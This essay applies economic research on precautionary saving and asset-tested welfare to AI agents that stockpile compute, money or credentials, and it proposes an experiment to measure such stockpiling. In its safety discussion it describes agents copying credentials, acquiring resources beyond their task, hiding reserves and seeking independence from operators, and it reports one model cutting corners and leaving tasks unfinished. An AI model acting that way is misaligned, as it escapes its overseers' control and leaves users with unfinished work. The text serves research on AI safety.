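# Whether guaranteed access to resources reduces precautionary stockpiling by AI agents

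## Why agents build reserves and what a backstop offers instead

Precautionary saving is the extra money people set aside because the future is uncertain. Public insurance can reduce it, because people who expect help in a bad year have less need to save for one. The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which are software systems, usually built around a large language model, that pursue a task over many steps by running code, searching the web or operating other programs. An agent can run short of computing power, money or permissions partway through a task, and it may respond by gathering more than it currently needs. AI safety researchers worry that agents that accumulate resources could become harder to supervise or stop. If fear of shortage drives some of this accumulation, a dependable promise of future access might reduce it.

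### Saving against a bad year

A worker who earns $40,000 this year and is certain to earn $40,000 next year has no reason to save, leaving aside interest and impatience, because she would only be moving money between two identical years. If next year's pay will instead be either $20,000 or $60,000, with equal chances, her expected income is the same, but an extra dollar would be worth far more to her in the bad year than in the good one. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which doubling her spending halves the value of one more dollar, she saves about $4,500 this year. All of it is precautionary, since she would have saved nothing had she been certain of earning $40,000.

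She saves because of what economists call prudence. Losing $20,000 would raise the value of an extra dollar to her by more than gaining $20,000 would lower it, so a wider spread of possible incomes makes saving more valuable on average. Mathematically, her utility function has a positive third derivative. Prudence is different from disliking risk. If the value of an extra dollar fell at a constant rate as her income rose, she could dislike the gamble and still save nothing extra because of it.

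Her $4,500 is a reserve, or resources she controls and holds for later use. Relying on it is self-insurance, meaning she covers her possible losses herself. The alternative is a backstop, a promise by another party to supply resources or help when she runs short, such as unemployment benefit or a sister's agreement to lend her the rent. When a public programme guarantees every household a minimum level of consumption, economists call that minimum a consumption floor. If a backstop leads the worker to save $1,500 instead of $4,500, it has crowded out $3,000 of her reserve.

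Many real households have little or no reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* tracks the share of American adults who would pay an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, and the share who could live for three months on a rainy-day fund. Both shares are lower than in 2021.

Backstops often come with an asset test, which withholds help from anyone whose assets exceed a limit. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for older and disabled people with little money, has a strict one. The Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Resources* (2026) puts the limit at $2,000 for an individual and $3,000 for a couple, not counting some possessions. Anyone over the limit at the beginning of a month gets no payment for that month.

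An asset test gives people a further reason not to save. *Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance* (Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, 1994) separates two effects. Support in bad times reduces a household's uncertainty, which reduces precautionary saving with or without a test. The test then acts as a 100 percent tax on the household's wealth if bad times arrive, because each dollar of savings displaces a dollar of help. The paper opens with the case of Grace Capetillo, a single mother on welfare in Milwaukee, whom the county charged with fraud in 1990 because her savings account had passed the $1,000 limit. It also finds that these programmes can change how much people save even if they never receive a payment, because households plan for the possibility of a bad year. If this carries over to AI agents, a backstop could affect an agent's behaviour even in runs where it never draws on the backstop.

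### What an AI agent can run short of

For an AI agent, a resource is anything it can use to finish a task and might later lack. Examples include compute (processor time) and room in the context window, which is the text a language model can take into account at once. Developers measure this room in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns users of its coding agent that the context window fills up fast and that performance gets worse as it fills. The table gives a plausible reserve and backstop for each main resource.

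| Resource | A reserve | A backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Spare machines, or an allowance that the agent leaves unspent | A promise of more processor time if the task runs over |
| Room in the context window | Free space, or notes in files outside the window | Automatic summarising, or a fresh window in which the work can continue |
| Money | A balance that the agent can spend by itself | A person or account that pays bills on request |
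| Credentials (passwords and access tokens) | Copies in the agent's own files | A service that logs in on the agent's behalf |
| Tools | Software and permissions that the agent obtains before it needs them | Access on request |
| A human's attention | Answers and approvals that the agent collects in advance | A person who will reply when the agent gets stuck |

Some of these backstops already exist. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the agent's code runs inside a container, an isolated computing environment. If the container fails, the agent receives an error message and can have a new one set up from a standard recipe. Passwords and tokens stay in a vault outside the container, and a separate program fetches them and contacts the outside service for the agent. The service also keeps a log of the whole session outside the context window, and the agent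 can reread parts of it. Anthropic designed the service this way for reliability and security, in particular to protect against attackers who trick an agent into revealing its tokens, but the design also removes some practical reasons for an agent to keep a spare machine or a private copy of a password.

A backstop for the context window can be as simple as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, includes sample text telling the agent that its window will be compacted automatically (earlier material will be summarised to free up space), so it can keep working indefinitely. The same text also tells the agent to build a reserve by saving its progress to memory before the window refreshes. This is sensible, because a summary may drop a detail that the agent later needs. Keeping a reserve is not a sign of misbehaviour in itself,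 though most people would be much happier to find that an agent had kept good notes than a stranger's password.

Money is a harder case because the backstop usually depends on another scarce resource. Anthropic recommends instructing agents that handle payments to prepare each payment request and leave its release to a person. Such an agent doesn't need its own balance, but it does need someone to be available and agree to release the payment.

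### Three reasons to accumulate

Worry about AI systems that gather resources usually starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists resources, information and open options among the means that others have proposed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

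Whether or not that thesis is right, an agent could find resources useful for several reasons, and a backstop would affect each very differently. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes listed eight motives people have for not spending their income, ranging from precaution to avarice. Three of them, precaution, enterprise and independence, have close counterparts in an AI agent.

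The worker in the example above is motivated by precaution, which Keynes lists first and describes as building up "a reserve against unforeseen contingencies". An agent with this motive holds more than its task requires in case the task takes longer than expected or a tool fails. It needs enough resources when something goes wrong, and it matters little whose they are. A backstop therefore addresses this motive directly. If the agent can count on receiving the compute it lacks as soon as it runs out, a private store is redundant and probably has some downside.

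Direct use is different because the agent can use more resources for its goal straight away. Keynes's nearest equivalent is enterprise, saving in order to carry out business or speculative projects. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, gives the extreme example of a system whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi. Such a system would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, since more hardware always yields more digits. It would have the same reason even if it knew its whole future supply in advance, so a promise to rescue it from shortage would not weaken this motive. Even a very generous backstop would only give it more to use. How many AI objectives resemble this one, and how many run out of uses for extra resources, is a separate question.

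The independence motive is the wish to act without needing anyone else's consent. Keynes describes people who save to enjoy "a sense of independence and the power to do things", often with no definite plan, and he notes that firms hold back earnings so that they can invest without turning to lenders or the market. For an AI agent, the motive would be strongest where it expected its provider to refuse. Even a perfectly reliable backstop is no use to an agent that intends to do something its operators would not approve, because they will honour the promise only for purposes they accept. This motive differs from doubt about whether the provider will keep its word, which belongs under precaution. A better guarantee can remove that doubt, but the wish for independence persists even when the guarantee is flawless. A promise with fewer conditions would still reduce the cases in which the agent needed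 its own resources.

A backstop could reduce accumulation for the other two reasons in one indirect way, through the asset test. Hubbard and colleagues mention a Connecticut student, Sandra Rosado, who saved $4,900 from part-time jobs to pay for college. Officials urged her to spend the money quickly and ordered her mother to repay $9,342 in benefits. The rule penalised her savings even though they had a definite purpose. A provider of compute could likewise refuse extra help to any agent with a private stock, which would discourage holding one for any purpose. An agent that valued its stock enough would still keep it and forgo the help, or hide it.

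All three motives can look the same from the outside, since each can leave an agent with more than it needs today. But the agent's behavior should differ somewhat depending on the motive. An agent that saves as a precaution leaves its reserve unused while the work goes well, whereas one that wants more resources for direct use spends them as they arrive. An agent that values independence should prefer a small resource it controls to a larger one on loan. These are rough guides at best, since a single stock of money or compute can serve several purposes at once.

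### The question in testable form

An experiment could test whether a credible promise of future access reduces what an AI agent acquires or keeps for itself when its current resources are held fixed. The argument that it would is an inference from economics, not an established result about AI systems. For households, the argument depends on prudence, meaning preferences that make people save more when risk rises. Nobody can assume that a language model has stable preferences over compute or money, let alone prudent ones.

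A simple test would run the same agent many times on the same task, with the same starting budget and opportunities to take more. In half the runs, experimenters would tell the agent that its provider will supply whatever else it needs if the budget runs out. They would count what the agent held back or acquired without using: unspent allowance, surplus permissions, copied credentials, and machines still running after the work was done. The difference between the two sets of runs would measure how much the guarantee crowds out stockpiling.

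Agents with and without the promise must start with the same budget, because a larger budget makes shortage less likely by itself and its effect could be mistaken for the promise's. The promise must also be credible, which depends on its reliability, the probability the agent assigns to the provider honouring the backstop when needed. The agent needs to be able to build a reserve, too. If every password stays in a vault, the agent will hold none, whatever its motives. Finally, the promise must come without instructions about how to behave. Anthropic's sample text about the context window would fail this requirement because it combines the assurance that space will not run out with a command never to stop early, and either could change the agent's behaviour.

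The closest thing to such a test so far came from ordinary product work. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that the AI company Cognition found Claude Sonnet 4.5 cutting corners or leaving tasks unfinished when it seemed to think it was running out of context, even with ample room left. The shortcuts stopped when Cognition switched on a mode with a one-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000. Usable space had not grown, so the change must have come from what the model took its limit to be. This gives some support to the general idea that expectations about resources affect behaviour. But it is one company's account of one model, and the behaviour was rushing, not hoarding. The model was also misled about the size of its present window, not promised help later.

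Compaction, which really does let an agent carry on past its context limit, had a weaker effect on the same problem. Developers call the early stopping "context anxiety", a label that need not imply any feeling. Anthropic reported that in Sonnet 4.5 it was so strong that compaction alone did not solve it. Engineers had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with written notes from the old one. With the next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had largely disappeared, and they dropped the resets. Changing the model did more to reduce early stopping than offering more room had.

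## How a guaranteed minimum reduces saving

In 1984, 30 percent of American households headed by someone in their fifties who had not finished high school had less wealth than one year's income, even counting their homes and cars. Among college graduates the share was under 5 percent. The standard theory of saving could not easily explain this gap, because it predicts that someone who earns half as much will save half as much and reach retirement with the same wealth relative to income.

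Hubbard and colleagues argued in the 1995 version of their paper that welfare programmes could explain much of the gap. Poorer households have a realistic chance of needing help one day, and only people without savings receive it. Their model covers a whole lifetime, but a two-year example is enough to show how it works.

### Saving without a guarantee

A freelancer earns 100 this year. Next year she will earn either 100 or 20, with equal chances. She can't borrow, her savings earn no interest, and she cares about both years equally. Her utility is logarithmic, so one more unit of spending is worth 1 divided by what she already spends that year. If she saves an amount s, she spends 100 − s now and either 100 + s or 20 + s next year. She should keep saving until the last unit is worth as much saved as spent:

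1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(100 + s) + ½ × 1/(20 + s)

Multiplying out gives s² + 40s − 2,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 29. She spends 71 this year, then 129 in a good year or 49 in a bad one.

Only part of the 29 is precautionary. Her income next year averages 60, which is less than she earns now, so she would save something even if she were certain to receive 60. To find that amount, suppose an insurer offers her actuarially fair cover, under which she pays in as much on average as she gets back. She gives up 40 in a good year and receives 40 in a bad one, so she always has 60. She then divides her two-year total of 160 evenly, spending 80 each year and saving 20, so the other 9 is precautionary saving.

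Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, showed how to calculate the strength of this motive from a utility function. Economists already measured how much a person dislikes risk by −v″/v′, where v is her utility from future spending and each prime mark means differentiating once. Kimball used the next derivative of each term, −v‴/v″, to measure prudence. Multiplying prudence by half the variance of a small risk gives approximately what he called the precautionary premium, the certain loss of future income that would affect saving as much as the risk does.

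For logarithmic utility, prudence is 2 divided by spending. The freelancer will spend 89 on average next year (60 of income plus 29 of savings), and the variance is 1,600, because her income is always 40 above or below its average. Her premium is prudence times half the variance, 2/89 × 800, or 18. The gamble therefore makes her save as much as she would if she were certain to earn 42 next year instead of 60. She would then have 142 to divide between the two years, so she would spend 71 this year and save 29, as before. The formula is exact in this case.

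With quadratic utility the premium would be zero, and she would save 20 with or without the gamble.

Insurance can reduce saving even when it is expensive. The freelancer would pay up to 9.7, due next year, to swap her gamble for a certain 60. At that price the insurance leaves her no better off, yet she saves 25 instead of 29. Kimball proved that voluntarily buying full insurance always raises current spending if a person minds a given gamble less as she gets richer. Most economists consider that assumption reasonable.

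### A free top-up

Public guarantees don't usually take money back in good years. Suppose instead that the government promises to raise the freelancer's income to 60 if she has a bad year. The top-up costs her nothing, she receives it whatever she has saved, and she is sure it will come. Her income next year is now either 100 or 60:

1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(100 + s) + ½ × 1/(60 + s)

This gives s² + 70s − 1,000 = 0, so she saves 12.

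Her saving has fallen by 17, but less than half of that is because she faces less risk. The rest is because the promise has made her richer, raising her average income next year from 60 to 80. If she were certain of 80, she would divide 180 evenly between the two years and save 10, compared with 20 if she were certain of 60. Being richer therefore accounts for 10 of the fall. The remaining 7 is a drop in precautionary saving, from 9 to about 2. Precautionary saving falls by roughly three quarters because halving the gap between her good and bad incomes cuts the variance to a quarter.

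Being richer reduces her saving here only because the money arrives later. Gruber and Yelowitz (1999), in *Public Health Insurance and Private Savings*, point out that a gift can also increase saving. They studied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. A family that qualifies for a few years doesn't have to pay for doctors during that time, and if it plans ahead, it may save some of the money it would have spent on them for when the cover ends. In theory, this could offset the fall in precautionary saving.

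The same complication would arise in an experiment on AI agents, because a free promise of extra compute makes an agent richer as well as safer. A smaller reserve would therefore not be enough to show that the agent had been saving as a precaution. Experimenters could add a third set of runs with a contract like the freelancer's fair insurance, which supplies compute when a task goes badly and takes away the same amount on average when it goes well. A fall in reserves under that contract would be better evidence of a precautionary motive.

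### When savings reduce the help

In the model of Hubbard and colleagues, help depends on what the household already has. Each year the household starts with its savings plus interest, adds its earnings, pays any unavoidable medical bills and receives a transfer if it qualifies for one. It then decides how much to spend, and the rest carries over to the next year. It cannot go into debt. Its aim is to get the highest expected utility over its lifetime, with later years counting somewhat less. The transfer follows this rule:

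transfer = max[0, (floor + medical costs) − (assets + earnings)]

Suppose a household has a floor of $7,000, earns $4,000 and has a medical bill of $3,000. If it has no savings, it receives $6,000. If it has saved $2,000, it receives $4,000. Either way, it has $7,000 left to spend after paying the bill.

The condition for the best choice makes this explicit. For two years, with equal chances of a good and a bad outcome, it is:

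U′(spending now) = ½ × U′(good-year spending) × (1 − Q in a good year) + ½ × U′(bad-year spending) × (1 − Q in a bad year)

U′ is the value of one more dollar of spending, and Q equals 1 if the household receives a transfer in a given outcome and 0 if it does not. The left side is the value of spending a dollar today, and the right side is the expected value of saving it. Wherever Q equals 1, that outcome drops out of the right side, because the asset test taxes savings at 100 percent. The full equation has another term for households that would like to borrow but cannot.

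If the freelancer has an asset-tested floor of 60 instead of the free top-up, she will spend 60 in a bad year whether she has saved nothing or 39. Her first unit of savings therefore helps her only in a good year, so it is worth ½ × 1/100, or 0.005. Spending it today is worth 1/100, or 0.01, so she saves nothing.

| Guarantee | Saving | Spending this year | Spending in a good year | Spending in a bad year |
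|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 71 | 129 | 49 |
| Fair insurance | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Free top-up to 60 | 12 | 88 | 112 | 72 |
| Asset-tested floor of 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

The free top-up and the asset-tested floor both pay her 40 in a bad year, so the asset test is the only reason she saves 12 with the top-up and nothing with the floor. Because she has no savings under the floor, she also has less to spend in a bad year, 60 instead of 72.

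She has to decide how much to save before she knows which year she will get, so even in the half of cases where she never receives a payment, she saves nothing instead of 29.

### Why saving can jump

Under an asset test, modest savings don't help the freelancer in a bad year, because she would have to save more than 40 before her own money lifted her above the floor. She can sensibly either rely on the floor or save enough never to need it, and a small change in her circumstances can switch her from one plan to the other.

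Suppose she earns more this year, while the floor and her prospects for next year stay the same. Her best plan is still to spend everything if she earns 187, but at 188 it is to save 70 and spend 118, so one extra unit of income reduces her spending by 69. In standard models people always spend more as they get richer, but Hubbard and colleagues show that an asset-tested floor can reverse this over some ranges of wealth.

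The jump occurs even without uncertainty. Suppose someone knows she will have no income next year, and the floor is again 60. If she has less than 240 today, she does best to spend it all now and live on the floor next year. If she has more than 240, she does best to save half. Because she knows her future income, none of her saving is precautionary, but the asset test can still eliminate it.

The test can also leave large reserves untouched. The freelancer who earns 188 would save the same 70 with no floor, so the programme has no effect on her saving, whereas a free top-up would have reduced it to 55. Gruber and Yelowitz recognised that families with substantial savings might similarly regard asset-tested Medicaid as irrelevant and go on saving as before. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a test strengthens or weakens the overall effect of a guarantee, though in their data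 the effect was stronger with one. An asset test for AI agents might likewise eliminate small stocks of compute without affecting the largest.

### The simulation

The household's lifetime problem is too complicated to solve by hand, so Hubbard and colleagues solved it on a supercomputer, working backwards from the last possible year of life. Their households start work at 21, retire at 65 and live to 100 at most. They don't know how long they will live, what they will earn before retirement or how large their medical bills will be. About 95 percent of a setback in earnings typically remains a year later.

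All households in the simulation have the same preferences, with a risk aversion of 3, which is a conventional value. They discount the future at 3 percent a year, the same as the interest rate. The researchers drew random histories for 16,000 families in each education group. They estimated the actual floor at about $7,000 a year by adding cash welfare, food stamps and the expected value of housing subsidies in 1984, and compared it with a floor of $1,000.

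| Households aged 50–59 | Floor of $1,000 | Floor of $7,000 | Actual, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school degree, wealth below one year's income | 1.6% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| No high school degree, receiving transfers | 0.2% | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| College degree, wealth below one year's income | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| College degree, receiving transfers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

With the low floor, almost everyone accumulates substantial wealth by their fifties, whatever their education. Raising the floor to $7,000 increases the share of households with little wealth by about 23 percentage points among those without a high school degree, but by only about 4 points among graduates. That $7,000 is about 41 percent of what a typical household without a high school degree could afford to spend each year over its lifetime, and about 22 percent for a graduate household. Living on the floor would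 be a much bigger drop in spending for graduates, so they save to avoid it.

Among less educated households, more than twice as many have low wealth as receive transfers. This fits the idea that a guaranteed minimum also discourages saving among households that aren't receiving transfers, though some of these may have received them earlier or had bad luck.

The model fits other groups less well. It predicts that 66 percent of graduates in their thirties have wealth below one year's income, when the true figure was 38 percent. It also overestimates the wealth of some less educated households. Among those in their fifties, the household at the 60th percentile has $147,000 in the simulation but had $59,000 in reality. Something else must have held down saving in the middle of this group, where the floor had less influence.

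The simulation also can't show how much of the change comes from each channel, because raising the floor simultaneously reduces risk, makes households richer on average and exposes more of them to the tax on savings. The asset limit stays at zero. Wellschmied (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Asset Means-Testing Income Support*, isolated the effect of the asset test by removing it from a different model, fitted to American households in the early 1990s, while leaving benefit levels unchanged. Removing the test reduced the share of households near retirement with less than $10,000 in financial assets from about 26 percent to about 6 percent. In that model, then, most of the households with so little had it because of the test rather than the support itself.

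Real asset tests usually count only some kinds of wealth, and Wellschmied's model reflects this by exempting houses and vehicles. In the survey data he used, the median household aged 50 to 64 and outside the labour force had only $435 in financial assets but about $27,000 in houses and vehicles. When he removed the test from the model, households kept roughly the same amount in houses and vehicles and added financial savings. They had therefore held houses and vehicles mostly for their own sake, rather than to get around the test.

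### Impatience as a rival explanation

A model can match the data and still be wrong about the cause. Some households may have little wealth simply because they would rather spend now. Other economists had already attributed low saving to this impatience, arguing that impatient people keep a small reserve for emergencies and never build up much more.

Hubbard and colleagues object that this explanation has to assume that savers are more patient, and they doubt that patience differs enough between education groups to explain such large gaps in wealth. They also tested it against changes in households' wealth between 1984 and 1989. When they removed the floor from their model and made everyone discount the future at 10 percent a year, far too many simulated households recovered from low wealth. The version with a $7,000 floor came very close to the real rate of recovery.

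More recent work gives impatience a larger role. *Who Are the Hand-to-Mouth?* (Aguiar, Bils and Boar, 2023) followed American families for up to 21 years. Households with low wealth tended to stay that way, and their spending did not grow faster than other people's. It should have grown faster if bad luck alone explained their low wealth, because they would have been holding back spending while they rebuilt their reserves. To match these patterns, Aguiar and colleagues needed a model in which many of the poorest households were relatively impatient and more willing to let their spending rise and fall.

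This is good evidence that bad luck is not the full explanation, but weaker evidence against the welfare explanation, because someone who relies on an asset-tested floor also has slow or negative spending growth. The freelancer in the example is perfectly patient, yet she spends 100 this year and expects to spend 80 on average next year.

Direct measurements of patience also don't show whether the poorest households have so little because of impatience or because of the safety net. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) had about 3,600 middle-aged Danes choose between smaller real payments soon and larger ones later, and matched their choices to official wealth records. The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third, and the gap persisted over 15 years. But at the bottom of the distribution,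 patience made almost no difference to wealth. Epper and colleagues think this is because people who can't borrow any more end up with the same low wealth however impatient they are. Patience clearly matters for saving in general, but impatience and the safety net could both keep the poorest households' wealth low, and an impatient household has even less reason to cut spending now to avoid relying on the guaranteed minimum later.

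Differences in patience should be less of a problem in experiments on AI agents, because researchers can run the same agent with and without a guaranteed minimum, which they can't do with a household.

Hubbard and colleagues compared household surveys from 1962 and 1983 and found no large change in wealth, although spending on means-tested programmes grew by more than half over that period. This was a poor test of their theory. Most of the extra money went to new claimants, and the real value of cash welfare and food stamps for a single mother's family of four rose by only about 5 percent. Medical costs and asset limits also changed. Hubbard and colleagues did not claim to have estimated the causal effect of welfare on saving, and they left a formal statistical test to others. A better test would need a programme that became more generous for some households but not for similar ones.

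## What happened to household saving when insurance changed

In 1996, the economist Martha Starr-McCluer compared American households and found that those with health insurance had more wealth than those without it, even though insured households should need less in savings.

Insurance was probably not the reason. Gruber and Yelowitz point out that whatever leads people to buy insurance may also affect how much they save. Chou, Liu and Hammitt (2003), in *National Health Insurance and precautionary saving*, suggest that people who strongly dislike risk are more likely both to buy insurance and to save. Suppose cautious households would have $20,000 in savings without insurance and $15,000 with it, while more relaxed households would have $5,000 and $4,000. Insurance reduces savings in both groups, but if only the cautious households buy it, insured households will have $15,000 and uninsured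 households $5,000.

Economists call this problem selection. It also affects comparisons between risky and safe jobs, since cautious people may both choose safe jobs and save more. The best solution is to study a change in insurance that households did not choose. Selection could also mislead researchers who study records of AI agents at work. If developers promise extra compute mainly to agents with long, unpredictable tasks, those agents may also hold the largest reserves, which would make the promise seem to encourage stockpiling.

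### Insurance without an asset test

Some programmes pay the same benefit however much a household has saved, so an asset test can't explain any fall in saving. One of the earliest in the United States was workers' compensation. Before 1911, workers hurt on the job generally had to show that their employer was at fault to claim anything. Over the next ten years, 43 states passed laws that made employers pay regardless of fault. Kantor and Fishback (1996), in *Precautionary saving, insurance, and the origins of workers' compensation*, estimated that these laws reduced private saving by about 25 percent. They used a federal survey of household budgets from 1917 to 1919, when a few states still had the old system and the rest paid benefits that varied widely.

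In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) used a sample of 7,475 working-class families. A worker who moved from Virginia, which had not yet switched to workers' compensation, to neighbouring Maryland would have gained about $11 a year in expected benefits. Their estimates imply that he would have saved $13 to $18 less, a drop equal to 18 to 25 percent of the average family's saving.

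Saving could fall by more than the benefits were worth because the $11 is an average over all workers, most of whom would never have a serious accident. When a worker died, his family received payments worth roughly two to eight years of his earnings in most states. A family relying on its own savings would have needed a similar sum in advance, whether or not the accident ever happened. A guarantee can therefore replace a reserve much larger than the guarantee's average cost. A company running many AI agents could similarly keep one shared stock of compute instead of many separate reserves, as long as the agents don't all run short at once.

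Workers relied on savings partly because they couldn't buy enough insurance. Only 10 percent of the families had an accident policy. Insurers struggled to tell careful workers from careless ones, and Aetna limited death benefits for coal miners to as little as $250, compared with up to $10,000 for doctors. Fishback and Kantor show that if workers could have bought all the fairly priced insurance they wanted, they would have responded to better benefits by buying less insurance and saving more. Only workers who couldn't get enough insurance would have saved less.

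Many of these workers also paid for their new benefits through lower wages. In coal mining, hourly earnings fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, though wages in the unionised building trades barely changed. For the miners, at least, workers' compensation was more like the freelancer's fair insurance than her free top-up.

One weakness of this research is that it compares families in different states, not the same families before and after the change. The states without workers' compensation were mostly in the South, where people may have saved less anyway. But when Fishback and Kantor left those states out, the estimated effect was larger.

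Engen and Gruber (2001), in *Unemployment insurance and precautionary saving*, also used differences between states. States set their own unemployment benefits, so similar workers can expect to get back different shares of their wages if they lose their jobs. Engen and Gruber compared these shares, called replacement rates, with the financial assets households reported in a national survey. They estimated that halving the replacement rate would raise the average worker's financial assets by 14 percent, or $241.

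The extra savings would protect a worker only briefly. If she earns $400 a week and benefits normally replace half of it, halving them costs her $100 for every week she is out of work, and the extra savings would cover that loss for less than two and a half weeks. The 14 percent may also be too high. In an earlier version of the paper, Engen and Gruber found that raising the replacement rate by 10 percentage points lowered financial assets by 1.4 to 5.6 percent. Halving this worker's benefits lowers her replacement rate by 25 points, which on those figures would raise her assets by 3.5 to 14 percent.

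The differences between workers are more persuasive than the exact size of the effect. Benefits reduced saving more among people with a high risk of unemployment and less among older workers, as Engen and Gruber's model of precautionary saving predicts. *Incomplete Insurance and Open-Economy Spillovers of Labor Market Reforms* (2026) simulates Germany's Hartz IV reform, which cut unemployment benefits. Employed workers in the model save more after the cut, but this is a simulated result, not a measurement of what German households did.

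Taiwan made a much bigger change when it introduced national health insurance in March 1995. The insured share of the population rose from 57 percent in 1994 to 97 percent in 1998. Government employees gained least because their old insurance already covered their spouses, children and parents, while most other workers had insurance only for themselves. Chou and colleagues compared changes in the two groups' saving between 1991 and 1998. Relative to government employees' families, saving fell by 13.7 percent in private-sector families where only one spouse worked and by 8.6 percent where both did.

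The new insurance had no asset test, and families had little choice about when they got it. Some people may have taken government jobs for the insurance, but Chou and colleagues argue that this would make the true effect larger than their estimate. If the people who chose private-sector jobs worried less about medical bills, they would have had less precautionary saving to give up.

Families with one spouse in government and the other in the private sector provide a check on the comparison. They already had cover for everyone, so their saving should have changed no more than that of government families. Instead, it fell by about 5 percent relative to government families. This drop was not statistically significant, but it is more than half the 8.6 percent effect found for couples who both worked in the private sector, so some of that effect may have had nothing to do with insurance. When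 Chou and colleagues added the mixed families to the comparison group, the estimates were somewhat smaller but still statistically significant.

The effect was largest among the households that saved least. Chou and colleagues see this as support for Kimball's suggestion that prudence declines as people get richer, since a large medical bill is a bigger threat to someone with little wealth. *Health insurance and savings over the life cycle* (2004) reports that younger Taiwanese households reduced their precautionary saving more than older ones, which matches the pattern for American unemployment insurance.

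### Medicaid with and without an asset test

Gruber and Yelowitz used Medicaid to measure the effects of insurance and of an asset test within the same programme. Until 1984 Medicaid mainly covered single mothers on cash welfare and their children. Over the next decade the federal government and the states opened it to many more children and pregnant women, but at different times and on different terms. In December 1989, for example, a family with a baby could qualify with an income of up to 75 percent of the poverty line in Colorado and up to 225 percent in Vermont. By 1992 about a third of American children were eligible.

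Gruber and Yelowitz first estimated how much each family stood to gain from Medicaid. They took average medical costs by age and sex and added up the costs that Medicaid would cover for the family, now and in later years. If a state covered children under six, a family with a one-year-old stood to gain more than a family with a five-year-old because it had more years of coverage left.

Gruber and Yelowitz could not just compare families that qualified with families that did not, because qualifying depends on income, and savings affect income through the interest they earn. Some parents may also work less in order to qualify. They therefore used an instrument, which is a measure that helps predict a family's eligibility but should have no other connection with its saving. They applied each state's rules for each year to a national sample of women and children, and calculated what share would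 qualify at each age and level of education. A state's figure therefore depended on its rules and not, for example, on how poor its residents without a high school diploma were. They also compared families within the same state and year, so that a local recession or a change in cash welfare could not explain the results.

For every $1,000 of medical costs that Medicaid would cover, households were 0.81 percentage points less likely to have any net wealth, and those with any had 2.51 percent less. The average eligible household in 1993 had $5,111 of such costs. Combining the two effects, Gruber and Yelowitz estimated that Medicaid reduced the wealth of eligible households by 16.3 percent, or by 25 to 32 cents for each dollar of costs covered. Eligible households made up about a third of the sample but owned only 8 percent of its wealth, so total wealth fell by 1.3 percent.

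The 16.3 percent figure compares Medicaid in 1993 with having no Medicaid, a situation Gruber and Yelowitz never observed. They estimated the effect of the expansions between 1984 and 1993 at 7.2 percent.

The wealth data may also be unreliable. Hurst and Ziliak (2004), in *Do Welfare Asset Limits Affect Household Saving?*, cite research showing that the survey behind these figures, which Engen and Gruber also used, seriously underestimates what households own. But Gruber and Yelowitz found in a separate spending survey that Medicaid raised eligible households' spending on everyday goods by 4.2 percent, as we would expect if they were saving less.

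While Medicaid was expanding, most states dropped its asset test, and by mid-1989 fewer than ten still had one. The table compares the effect of eligibility with and without the test.

| Effect of each $1,000 of medical costs covered | No asset test | Asset test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households with any net wealth | down 0.78 points | down 0.93 points |
| Wealth of households that have some | down 1.81% | down 4.37% |
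| Spending on everyday goods | up 0.48% | up 0.89% |

For a household with some wealth and the average $5,111 of costs covered, these figures imply about 9 percent less wealth without an asset test and about 22 percent less with one. Health insurance therefore seems to reduce saving by itself, and an asset test more than doubles the reduction. The test had little effect on whether households had any wealth, probably because they could keep the first $1,000 or $2,000 and still qualify.

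The comparison between states is less reliable than the overall result, because each state chose when to drop the test. Families in the states that kept it may have responded differently to Medicaid for other reasons.

### Changing the asset limit

If asset tests discourage saving, people who might need welfare should save more when the asset limit rises and less when it falls. Economists have tested this directly and found conflicting results.

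Until 1981, American states could set the asset limit for cash welfare as high as $2,000 per person and $8,000 per family, though most chose much lower limits. The federal government then cut the maximum to $1,000 per family. In *Does Means-Testing Welfare Discourage Saving?*, Powers (1998) studied 229 women who headed their own households and found that they saved about 25 cents less between 1978 and 1983 for every dollar that their state's limit fell.

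An earlier working paper by Powers (1995) compared women's wealth across states in 1978, before the federal change. On average, women had 50 cents more wealth for each extra $1 in their state's limit. This difference fell to 30 cents after Powers corrected for the possibility that states had set their limits partly based on their residents' wealth.

Hurst and Ziliak studied a later reform and found no similar effect. After Congress overhauled cash welfare in 1996, 41 states and the District of Columbia raised their asset limits above $1,000, many of them to encourage saving. Hurst and Ziliak followed single mothers from 1994 to 2001 and compared them with male heads of household and women without children, who were very unlikely to receive welfare. Their average estimates of how a $1,000 higher limit affected saving ranged from a fall of $80 to a rise of $10. The top of their margin of error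 was a rise of $50, whereas Powers's 1998 result would imply a rise of about $250.

The result depends somewhat on how researchers analyse the data. In an earlier draft, *Welfare Reform and Household Saving* (2001), Hurst and Ziliak reported that higher limits modestly increased liquid savings, such as money in bank accounts, among the households most likely to need welfare. They found no effect on broader measures of saving.

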